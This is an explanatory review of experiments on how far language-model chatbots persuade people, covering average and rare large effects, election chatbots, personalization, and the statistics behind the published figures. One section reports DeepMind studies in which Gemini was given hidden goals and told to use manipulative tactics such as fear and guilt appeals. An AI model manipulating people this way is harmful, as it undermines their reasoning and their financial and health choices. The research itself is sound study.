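# Experiments on personalized AI persuasion and what they show about rare, very large effects

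## What is a tail effect, and how can a persuasion experiment bear on one?

Researchers who study AI persuasion test how far language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people think and do. In experiments since 2023, a model has written a message for someone, debated with them or talked with them for a few minutes. The researchers then compare these people's opinions with those of people who had no such contact. They nearly always report the result as an average, in points of opinion change per person.

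A tail effect is a rare, very large effect, either on one person's beliefs or through what one persuaded person then does. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a graph showing how often each size of effect occurs. Someone who worries about AI persuasion may care little if a million people each shift slightly on housing policy, but a great deal if a handful have their beliefs overturned, or if one of them holds public office. An average effect is only indirect evidence about these rare cases.

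### The basic experiment

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a design broadly similar to most in the field. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant received one political issue at random, rated their agreement with a stance on it from 0 to 100 across three questions, and wrote a short explanation of their view. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to different conditions. Some had a text conversation with a language model instructed to argue for the stance, others read a single message that they could not reply to, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged about seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

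The average treatment effect of the conversation is the mean final rating among people who had it, minus the mean final rating in the control group. It differs from the change between a person's first and second ratings, which can include drift unrelated to the AI. People reconsider when they are asked a question twice, and those who gave an extreme first rating tend to give a milder second one. The control group drifts in the same way, so the subtraction removes the drift. This works because random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation, including traits that nobody thought to measure. The first ratings mainly make the estimate more precise, because adjusting for them removes differences between people that existed before the study.

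Dropouts can undo some of this protection. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, and there was some sign that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore reran the analysis with each missing final rating set to the person's first rating, and their main results held.

Let Y₁ be the rating a person would give after the conversation and Y₀ the rating the same person would give without it. The individual effect is Y₁ − Y₀, and the average treatment effect is the mean of Y₁ − Y₀ across everyone. Each person either has the conversation or doesn't, so an experiment of this kind can't observe an individual effect, but the difference between the two groups' average ratings estimates the average effect.

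Studies differ in what the control group does and in how they score the answers, and both affect what the numbers mean. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, showed their control group a video on an unrelated subject and converted a five-point scale into a yes-or-no measure of support. In one of their experiments, a chatbot raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. Each of those points is one person in a hundred, whereas a percentage point in Hackenburg and colleagues' study is one step on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. A yes-or-no measure registers a small change of opinion that crosses the cutoff, but not a 40-point change that stays below it.

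### Four ways to average 9.4

Across all the conversational conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the average effect was 9.4 points on the 0 to 100 scale. Very different patterns of individual effects can produce the same average.

| Who moves, and how far | Arithmetic | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 9.4 points | 1 × 9.4 | 9.4 |
| One person in five moves 47 points, the rest do not move | 0.2 × 47 | 9.4 |
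| Half move 28.8 points toward the AI's position, half move 10 points away | 0.5 × 28.8 − 0.5 × 10 | 9.4 |
| Ninety-nine people in a hundred move 8.9 points, one moves 58.9 | 0.99 × 8.9 + 0.01 × 58.9 | 9.4 |

The contrast is clearest in the second row, though one person in five is not rare. The last row is closer to the tail effects people worry about, and there the outlier has little effect on the average, which falls from 9.4 to 8.9 without that person. If one person in a thousand moves 80 points, the average rises by 0.08 of a point.

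Nobody can move more than 100 points on a 100-point scale, so an average effect of 9.4 points means that at least 9.4% of people moved toward the AI's position, which is more than a tiny minority. Where people start also limits how far they can move. Someone who begins at 60 can rise by 40 at most. Participants who initially disagreed with the stance had more room to move, and the average effect among them was 15.2 points. This is also an average, so it doesn't show how far each person moved. If one in five of these participants accounted for all of the movement, each would have had to move 76 points, which is possible only for people who began at 24 or below.

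So the average is good evidence that the conversations moved a fair number of people, but poor evidence about whether a few moved much further than the rest. A technique could double the average without producing a tail, or leave the average about the same while greatly changing the views of one listener in several thousand.

### Tails in belief and tails in consequences

A tail effect can be in belief or in consequences. In a belief tail, a few people change their minds enormously, say from 5 to 90 on the agreement scale. In a consequence tail, a few persuaded people do something that matters far more than what the rest do. An official might shift by ten points and cast a deciding vote differently, and an even smaller shift might lead someone already close to violence to commit it.

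With enough participants, an attitude scale can in principle detect a tail in belief. It cannot detect a tail in consequences, because a ten-point shift counts the same whether the participant is an official or a student. Even perfect measurements of how far each participant moved would provide almost no information about consequences. One person can be in both tails or only one, so evidence against one tail is not necessarily evidence against the other.

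Exposure to false and inflammatory content on social media is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme cases make up a large share of the total. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. The typical user sees very little of this content, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to posts from Russian influence accounts around the 2016 US election, and 10% accounted for 98%. Budak and colleagues conclude that the risk of real-world harm is greatest in this tail, and they want platforms and researchers to measure it directly instead of reporting averages. They also note that politicians and journalists can carry a falsehood to a much larger audience than it reached online. This is a tail in consequences, which depends more on who believes or repeats the claim than on how many people do.

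The parallel is limited because those percentages measure exposure, which can have a heavy tail even when its effects on people do not. Heavy consumers of extreme content mostly held extreme views already and went looking for it, and the research that Budak and colleagues cite found no link between seeing the Russian posts and changes in voters' attitudes or behaviour.

### What persuasion could do before chatbots

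Before language models, the evidence on political persuasion gave little reason to expect large effects of any kind. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments, which tested real campaigns' contact with real voters, and added nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. In US general elections, the average effect of contact on which candidate people chose was zero. Their best guess from the earlier studies was that contact in the last two months persuades about one in 800 voters, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175. Contact could sway people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to choose. Contact long before a general election also seemed to work, but the effect had faded by the time people voted.

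An average effect of zero could still hide large effects that cancel out or are confined to a small part of the electorate. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested that possibility with survey experiments, in which participants watch what the researchers show them. Over 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign, they showed 34,000 people either campaign advertisements (49 in all) or a car insurance advertisement. The campaign advertisements moved candidate ratings by 0.05 on a five-point scale and intended votes by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on votes was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in battleground states and elsewhere, and for both attack and promotional advertisements.

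This is good evidence against a large effect in any of those groups, but much weaker evidence about scattered individuals. If one viewer in a thousand reacted very strongly to an advertisement, and those viewers were spread evenly across parties and states, the group averages would all look just like those Coppock and colleagues found.

Conversation had a better record than advertising, at least on some subjects. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported that doorstep conversations with 501 people in South Florida had durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, used three field experiments to try to identify what made such conversations effective. In one of them, canvassers who only made arguments about unauthorized immigrants had no detectable effect. Canvassers who made the same arguments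 but also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with the voter reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The average change was still modest, at 0.08 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's attitudes differ.

Dialogue may persuade more than an advertisement does because the listener has to take part and the speaker can answer the listener's objections as they come up. But each conversation needed a trained person at the door or on the phone. In Kalla and Broockman's three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters, about 30 each. Holding a hundred times as many conversations would have taken roughly a hundred times as much labour. Language models remove that constraint, which is the main reason for asking about tails now. Even if the typical conversation has no more effect than it used to, a campaign can hold vastly more of them, so rare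 outcomes are more likely to occur.

### From a conversation to a consequence

A series of conditions must hold for a cheap chatbot to lead to a rare, serious outcome, and a persuasion experiment tests few of them because it assumes some and ends before others arise.

A conversation with an AI can persuade people only if they take part in it. Chen and colleagues build on the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that most studies of language models test only the second. Survey participants are paid for their time, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that it is unclear how many people would voluntarily sit through a demanding political discussion with an AI.

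The conversation then has to move the person. A tail in belief requires a very large shift, while a tail in consequences requires only enough to cross some threshold. Tailoring the conversation to the person may move them further, but it isn't necessary, since a conversation could change someone's life without the model knowing anything about them beforehand. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues found small gains from tailoring and took this as support for theories in which people vary little in which arguments persuade them. The result is weaker evidence about whether some people would be swayed by almost any argument, because tailoring wouldn't help with them either.

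The change has to last until the person has a chance to act on it, and the person then has to act. Most experiments end with a rating on a scale, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) measured real donations to the charity Save the Children. Its AI systems were more than three times as effective at raising money as professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. A donation is better evidence than a rating because the person gives up money, although donating is also easy and socially approved. Whether an act matters depends on who does it and in what circumstances, and random samples of the public contain few people with unusual influence.

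Finally, the persuasion has to be cheap enough for someone to attempt it at scale, or against well-chosen targets. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but those figures are for an average success, not a rare one.

Some invented rates show how these conditions combine. Suppose one conversation in a thousand changes a person's beliefs drastically, half of those changes last, and one in a hundred people whose change lasts takes some serious action because of it. The expected number of serious acts is the number of conversations × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.01. For the 6,869 voters in Kalla and Broockman's experiments, that comes to 0.03. If all 76,977 people in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had talked with the AI, it would be about 0.4, so even an experiment that large would probably include no such act.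 For a million conversations, it is five. The share of conversations that change someone drastically and the share of changed people who then act could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and each such error would change the expected number by the same factor.

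## How far does one conversation with an AI move opinions and decisions?

Three large sets of experiments, published in December 2025 and March 2026, measured how much one text conversation with a persuasive AI changes people's opinions and, in some cases, their choices. The average effects range from about 3 points to more than 20 on scales from 0 to 100. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers compared the conversation with, so interpreting the averages requires knowing how each study was designed.

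### Arguing about British politics

Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4-point average covers 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers took ten of the issues from YouGov polls, choosing ones with moderate public support so that opinion had room to move. They drew the rest from YouGov's list of topics and from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote stances on subjects such as mortgage rates and public sector pay. Many people won't have thought hard about these questions, so their answers probably move more easily than a preference between two famous politicians would.

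Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but they averaged seven turns out of a possible ten, which suggests they found the conversations at least tolerable.

The preprint described 76,977 participants, but according to a February 2026 correction to the version in *Science*, that is the number of responses. The number of people was smaller because some had more than one conversation. This has little effect on the average but matters more for the tails of the distribution, because fewer people could have shown an unusual reaction.

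Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than a message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues consider the advantage of conversation conclusive. They note that it contrasts sharply with the results of smaller studies, citing *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which asked people about immigration and schools. Hackenburg and colleagues' larger samples make their result more reliable on whether conversation has an advantage, but they don't explain why it does. The model may do better because it can answer what the person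 has just said. But a nine-minute exchange also has room for many more arguments than a 200-word text, and it keeps the person thinking about the subject for longer. To separate these explanations, a study would need a comparison group that spent nine minutes reading a text as long as the conversation.

The likelihood of rare, very large effects depends on how dialogue persuades people. If it works by finding the one objection that holds a particular person back, it could produce large changes in a few people whom no fixed message would have reached. If it works by supplying more material, its effects are more likely to be spread across everyone.

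### Two chatbots, opposite candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) examines candidate preferences, which are harder to change, in three national elections. It also reports an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize and regulate psychedelic drugs.

In the election experiments, participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100. In the US version, they also chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote about how they viewed the candidates on it. The chatbot usually received this information, then argued for one candidate. The US conversations lasted three rounds, and the chatbot could search the web for current facts.

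These three experiments had no control group. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one candidate or the other, and the main result is the gap between the two groups' final ratings. If one chatbot moves people 5 points to the left and the other moves people 5 points to the right, the gap is 10 points, even though each chatbot moved people only 5. The Massachusetts experiment made a similar comparison for people with middling views. For people with strong views, it used a control group whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs.

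| Experiment | People | What the researchers compared | Gap (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | Pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots | 2.9 |
| Canadian federal election | 766 | Pro-Carney and pro-Poilievre chatbots | 10.0 |
| Polish presidential election | 523 | Pro-Trzaskowski and pro-Nawrocki chatbots | 9.9 |
| Massachusetts, middling views | 193 | "Vote yes" and "vote no" chatbots | 22.7 |
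| Massachusetts, strong opponents | 99 | "Vote yes" chatbot and cats-and-dogs chatbot | 14.8 |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters | 209 | "Vote no" chatbot and cats-and-dogs chatbot | 5.6 |

The Canadian and Polish rows include only people whose chatbot had its normal instructions. The full samples were 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, and the others talked with chatbots that were restricted in how they could argue.

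The Canadian gap is slightly larger than Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4 points only because it combines the effects of two opposing chatbots. Relative to their own first ratings, Canadians moved 4.6 points toward Mark Carney after talking with a chatbot supporting him and 5.2 points toward Pierre Poilievre after talking with one supporting him. In Poland, both movements were 5.2 points. Each chatbot therefore moved opinions by about half the full gap, and probably by about half as much as the average conversation on British policy issues. These before-and-after changes also include any drift in opinion unrelated to the chatbots, which a control group would have removed.

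Press accounts sometimes blur the difference between the effect on opposition voters and the average effect on all voters. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the Canadian and Polish chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. That isn't the average for all voters, but it could be true of opposition voters alone if people who already supported the chatbot's candidate hardly moved. In the US, according to AIhub, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump.

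American preferences were unusually stable. A statistical model based mainly on people's first ratings explained 94% of the variation in their final ratings, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. The figure is higher partly because Americans began further apart, so the same change in ratings made up a smaller share of the total variation. Still, if the conversations had often overturned preferences, first ratings would have predicted final ratings much less well.

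The Massachusetts result for strong opponents suggests large individual effects more strongly. These people all began below 20, and those who talked to the "vote yes" chatbot ended 14.8 points more favourable on average than the control group. With only 99 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 24 points. The standard error implies that final ratings across the two groups had a standard deviation of roughly 22 points, even after adjusting for where people started. That is a wide spread for people who began within 20 points of each other, and some must have ended far above their first rating. The spread doesn't show how many did, or how much of it is due to careless answering.

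Strong supporters moved only 5.6 points in the other direction. They had as much room to move as the opponents, so the limits of the scale can't explain the difference. Perhaps the case for legalization included more that was new to its opponents, or the "vote no" chatbot argued its side less well.

### From preferences to votes

A shift of a few points on a preference scale may not change anyone's vote. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, one referee objected that a move from 100 to 98 is not very meaningful and asked for an analysis of people who crossed the scale's midpoint.

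Lin and colleagues report how people said they would vote if the election were held that day. In the US, the share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot than among people who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The equivalent difference for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada, the differences were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre. So the conversations changed some stated decisions. But these are net figures, and they include people who had been undecided or had planned not to vote, as well as people who switched candidates.

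The American chatbots also tried to affect turnout by encouraging their own candidate's supporters to vote and giving the other side's supporters reasons to abstain, such as the tiny chance that one vote would decide the result. The encouragement raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by a little over 2 points, even though the typical Trump supporter had started at 100. The reasons to abstain had no detectable effect.

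It is unclear how far these effects depend on people's trust in the chatbot. Nature Asia (2025) states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the supplementary methods for the US experiment state that researchers told participants the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed in the debriefing that it had instructions to persuade. People may be less wary of a source they think is neutral, so an openly partisan chatbot might have been less persuasive.

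### What happens when the chatbot can't use facts

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The gap between the opposing chatbots fell by 5.9 points in Canada, to about 4.2, and by 7.7 points in Poland, to about 2.2. One of these chatbots argued by analogy instead, comparing the Canadian economy to a garden and Carney to a skilled gardener.

The result is good evidence that persuasion here depended on the substance of what the chatbot wrote, and that friendly attention alone achieves much less. It is weaker evidence about facts specifically, because the instructions also banned counterevidence, critical thinking and any strategy based on reason, and left out the normal instruction to address the person's concerns and counter their arguments. The chatbot therefore lost its facts, its arguments and much of its ability to adapt within the conversation,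 and the experiment doesn't show how much each loss contributed.

In Poland, the chatbot without facts may have backfired. Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points toward his opponent after talking with a chatbot that praised Nawrocki. Lin and colleagues treat this as an effect of the conversation. But the experiment had no untreated group, so it is hard to rule out that some of the movement was the usual drift of extreme ratings toward the middle.

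Another set of restricted Polish chatbots could not tailor their arguments to the person, a comparison that belongs with the other evidence on personalization.

### Slanted advice about policy, money and health

Google DeepMind's researchers came closer to testing decisions by asking people to act on their opinions. They studied manipulation, which they define as influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

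Each country had one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health. In the policy studies, the AI argued for or against a national policy. In the finance studies, people divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the US, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

About a third of participants talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as steering them toward the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or invent anything. The control group turned over information cards that also favoured one side. The results therefore measure how much more the AI swayed people than slanted cards did, and probably understate its total effect.

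The researchers counted how many people changed sides by starting out opposed to the goal and crossing the midpoint of the scale. Among people who began neutral or in agreement, they counted how many moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They then offered everyone two chances to act. The first was a petition in the policy studies and a consultation with an adviser in the other two. The second was to give up or risk bonus money on a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. When they chose, participants didn't know that the charities and products were made up.

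| Outcome | Slanted cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did. In health, only the manipulative one did. The chatbots affected actions less than opinions. They raised petition signing from 34% to about 40%, but they had a statistically clear effect on money only in finance and no clear effect on requests for advice. Participants in finance decided whether to put an extra bonus, $1 in the US, into the allocation they had just chosen, whichever fund it favoured. More investment could therefore mean that the conversation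 made people more confident in their own choice, whether or not they had followed the AI's advice.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the research, reports that the AI was least effective on health, which is true relative to the cards. Among people who began neutral or in agreement, the manipulative chatbot strengthened the opinions of 49% in finance and 59% in health. The cards strengthened the opinions of only 17% in finance but 58% in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. So on this measure, the chatbot looks weak in health largely because the health cards were more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference. They also note that participants found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, and suggest that Gemini's safety training may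 have held it back.

Manipulative tactics did not reliably make the chatbot more persuasive. In the policy studies, 30.3% of responses from the chatbot instructed to manipulate contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% from the other chatbot. Yet the two chatbots did not differ detectably on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, nine of twelve comparisons showed no clear difference. The manipulative chatbot did better on the other three, which were one belief measure in finance and both belief measures in health.

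People were less likely to move toward the AI's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't establish that guilt backfires, because a model may use guilt when someone is already resisting. The counts are also rough, because another language model did the labelling and agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult examples.

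The Indian results differed from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health studies, for example. But these comparisons pool people who talked with the AI and people who saw only cards, so they don't establish that the AI's own effect differed between countries. The differences could reflect how readily people accept such offers in general.

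Like other yes-or-no measures, counts of people who changed sides don't show how far anyone moved, so they reveal less about individual effects than they may seem to. Nearly a third of the people who began opposed changed sides on policy after reading just a few cards.

### Paid participants and small stakes

All these experiments used paid participants. A referee of Lin and colleagues' paper suggested that someone willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that distraction and cynicism would weaken the effect in a real campaign. The researchers chose the topic or offered a list of topics, and gave the AI one position to argue for. They measured opinions within minutes of the conversation, though Hackenburg and colleagues and Lin and colleagues also contacted some people again at least a month later.

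These conditions probably raise the average effect above what the same chatbots would have in everyday life. It is harder to guess how they change the rare, very large effects. Payment brings in people who would otherwise have ignored the chatbot, but a single short conversation excludes any effect that might build up over weeks of talking with an AI that someone has come to trust. A topic that suits an experiment is also unlikely to be the one where a particular person is most vulnerable.

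Ethics also limits the stakes. Akbulut and colleagues write that experimenters can't defensibly cause participants real harm, so they used small losses as a stand-in. In their American policy study, participants could give away at most a $3 bonus.

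## Does information about the person make the AI more persuasive?

In experiments, giving a language model personal information about the people it is trying to persuade has usually made it only slightly more persuasive. Many warnings about AI persuasion centre on the possibility that a campaign that knows a voter's age, party and main worries could have a model write an argument for that voter alone, at almost no cost. In the largest study, the gain from personal information was less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Some smaller studies report larger gains. In the best known of these, GPT-4 debated people, and the researchers originally reported that personal information made it significantly more persuasive, but they corrected that result in September 2026.

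### Four kinds of personalization

Researchers use the word "personalization" for at least four techniques, which give a model different things to work with.

| Technique | What the model has | What it has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic targeting | Facts such as age, gender, education and party | Which arguments appeal to people in that group |
| Matching to personality or values | A trait or outlook, such as openness to new experiences or political ideology | Which style or moral language suits people with that trait |
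| Using the person's stated reasons | The person's own explanation of their view | How to answer that particular explanation |
| Training on personal data | Many past conversations, with information about the people in them | Which replies tend to move which people |

A chatbot given no information about someone beforehand can still adapt during the conversation by responding to their first reply. If a person writes that they oppose a wind farm because it might kill birds, that reason is a better guide to persuading them than their age and education would be.

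In most chat experiments, even people in the "non-personalized" group get replies tailored to what they say. Comparing them with the personalized group therefore measures only the added effect of giving the model information about the person in advance. When the model sends a single message, it has no replies to draw on, so it can tailor the message only with that advance information.

### GPT-4's debates with 900 people

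Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested demographic targeting in short online debates. They recruited 900 Americans through Prolific and gave each a proposition to argue about, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They randomized whether the opponent was GPT-4 or another participant, and whether the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They also randomized whether the topic came from a group that people tend to feel weakly, moderately or strongly about. This 2 × 2 × 3 design had 50 debates in each of its 12 conditions.

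The debates had a four-minute opening, a three-minute rebuttal and a three-minute conclusion. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue, regardless of the participant's own view. GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. About three in four of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI, so it didn't have to pass as human to be persuasive.

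Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Salvi and colleagues estimated the odds that people agreed more with their opponent afterward, relative to the odds in debates between two humans who had no information about each other.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
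| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data differed detectably from the ordinary human opponent. Even that advantage was uncertain on topics where people hold strong opinions, with an estimate of +64.2% and an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%.

### What the 64.4% figure means

An 81.2% rise in odds is much smaller than an 81.2% rise in the number of people persuaded. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who reach it divided by the share who don't. If 40% of people who debate a human finish above some cutoff on the agreement scale, their odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.21, which corresponds to 54.7% of people. In this example, GPT-4 with personal data moves about 15 more people in every hundred above the cutoff.

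Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a contest, in which GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, given that the two were not equally persuasive. The same example shows where this number comes from. Pair a random person who debated GPT-4 with a random person who debated a human:

- Only the person who debated GPT-4 finishes above the cutoff: 0.547 × 0.6 = 32.8% of pairs.
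- Only the person who debated a human does: 0.453 × 0.4 = 18.1% of pairs.
- Both do, or neither does: the remaining 49.1%.

Excluding ties, GPT-4 wins 32.8 ÷ (32.8 + 18.1) = 64.4% of the contests. The 40% starting figure is invented, but any other would give the same answer because the calculation always reduces to 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812). The result is exact for a single cutoff and slightly too high for a scale with five possible answers.

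Press coverage tends to omit that the 64.4% figure excludes ties. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* reports that models such as GPT-4 were more persuasive than humans 64% of the time, but in the example GPT-4 won only a third of all pairs. Calling GPT-4 "64% more persuasive" would also be wrong, because 64.4% is the share of untied pairs it won, not a measure of how much further it moved people's opinions. An opponent only as persuasive as a human would win 50% of those pairs.

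The average changes in opinion were small. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports the raw changes for the first 820 participants. People who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved an average of 0.14 points toward its side on the five-point scale, while those who debated an ordinary human opponent moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by writing out their own arguments before reading anyone else's. If so, GPT-4 had to overcome that effect to move people toward its side. But the study had no group that skipped the debate, so it can't show how much GPT-4 changed opinions overall.

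### Was it the personal data?

Measuring the effect of personal information requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it, because GPT-4 might beat a human even without the data. Each of those GPT-4 groups had only 150 people. The original article reported a significant difference between them (P = 0.04) and concluded that targeted GPT-4 strongly outperformed the untargeted version.

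The original result from Salvi and colleagues rested on a calculation error. In an *Author Correction* (2026), they report that personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07. The estimate is still large, and a bigger study might confirm it, but the result is also compatible with no benefit. The researchers now advise caution about attributing the effect to personalization rather than to GPT-4's general persuasiveness.

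The corrected article still concludes that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. This conclusion depends on the difference between GPT-4's estimated gain of 48.7% and the humans' estimated loss of 15.7%, neither of which is clearly different from zero. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The human debaters also had to read and use the information without extra time.

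It isn't clear what GPT-4 did with the personal data. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4's targeted and untargeted arguments. They think the data may have changed which issues GPT-4 raised, but they haven't tested this.

### Small gains and null results

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no benefit from using demographic facts in single messages. If these facts were as useful as the debate estimate suggests, they should help most in a single message, where the model has nothing else to go on. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages about digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy. Participants received a message written for up to nine of their own attributes, one written for the wrong attributes, or a generic one.

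Compared with a control group, generic messages raised average support by 6.2 percentage points, correctly targeted ones by 4.8 and falsely targeted ones by 3.1. The difference between generic and correctly targeted messages could be due to chance, but falsely targeted messages were clearly worse than generic ones. Each additional attribute given to GPT-4 raised support by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

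The results varied somewhat by issue. On sanctions against China, correctly targeted messages did clearly worse than generic ones (7.3 points versus 11.9). On NATO, they also did worse than generic messages (5.6 versus 8.4), but much better than falsely targeted ones (1.0). So GPT-4's tailoring affected how people responded, at least on NATO, but didn't improve on a generic argument.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found a similar result. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 write either a generic message or one based on traits and beliefs that participants had reported at the start of the survey. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people and another on schools with 1,819. All the AI treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the targeted message was not clearly better than the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect differences of 2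 points or more, which rules out a large advantage. But they could easily have missed a benefit of 1 point, which would be sizeable next to a total effect of 3.

Detecting a benefit that small takes a much larger sample, which Hackenburg and colleagues had. They also gave their models more detailed information about participants than most researchers do. The simplest of their three methods included the participant's initial rating and written explanation of their view in the model's instructions. The second trained the model on past conversations combined with the participants' ratings, explanations and nine demographic and political facts. The third used the same information to train a reward model, which picked the reply it predicted would most persuade the participant.

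Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points on the 0 to 100 scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Models without information about the person moved people 8.5 points, so the gain was about 5% of that effect. No single method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. These results are the best evidence that personalization has some benefit in conversation and that the average benefit is small.

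These models could all still respond to what people wrote. In one part of their Polish election experiment, Lin and colleagues came closer to removing this adaptation too. They withheld the participant's information from some chatbots and told them not to address the person's concerns, arguments or questions, or adjust their tone to the person's reactions. These chatbots could briefly acknowledge each reply, but then had to return to points that would suit a general audience.

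The gap in candidate preference between people who talked with the opposing chatbots was 9.9 points under normal instructions. Under these restrictions, it was an estimated 1.6 points smaller, which was not a significant difference. Banning facts and reasoned argument had reduced the gap by 7.7 points. If the chatbots had relied mainly on fitting their arguments to each person, these restrictions should have reduced the gap by much more than a sixth. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a confidence interval from a 6.0-point reduction, well over half the gap, to a 2.9-point increase.

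The restrictions did eliminate an effect on turnout, but the loss of personal information is a doubtful explanation. Among Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters, the chatbot supporting him normally raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points relative to the opposing chatbot. That effect also disappeared under another version of the instructions, which kept the personal information and dropped the guidance on how to argue.

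### Studies in which matching helped

The more favourable evidence comes mostly from studies that match messages to people's personality or values. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had people judge AI-written political messages that did or didn't fit their ideology. People rated the matching messages as more persuasive and were willing to donate more to politicians who used them. For each standard deviation more liberal someone was, they would give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician with a liberal message rather than a conservative one. The effect came largely from messages about fairness and loyalty.

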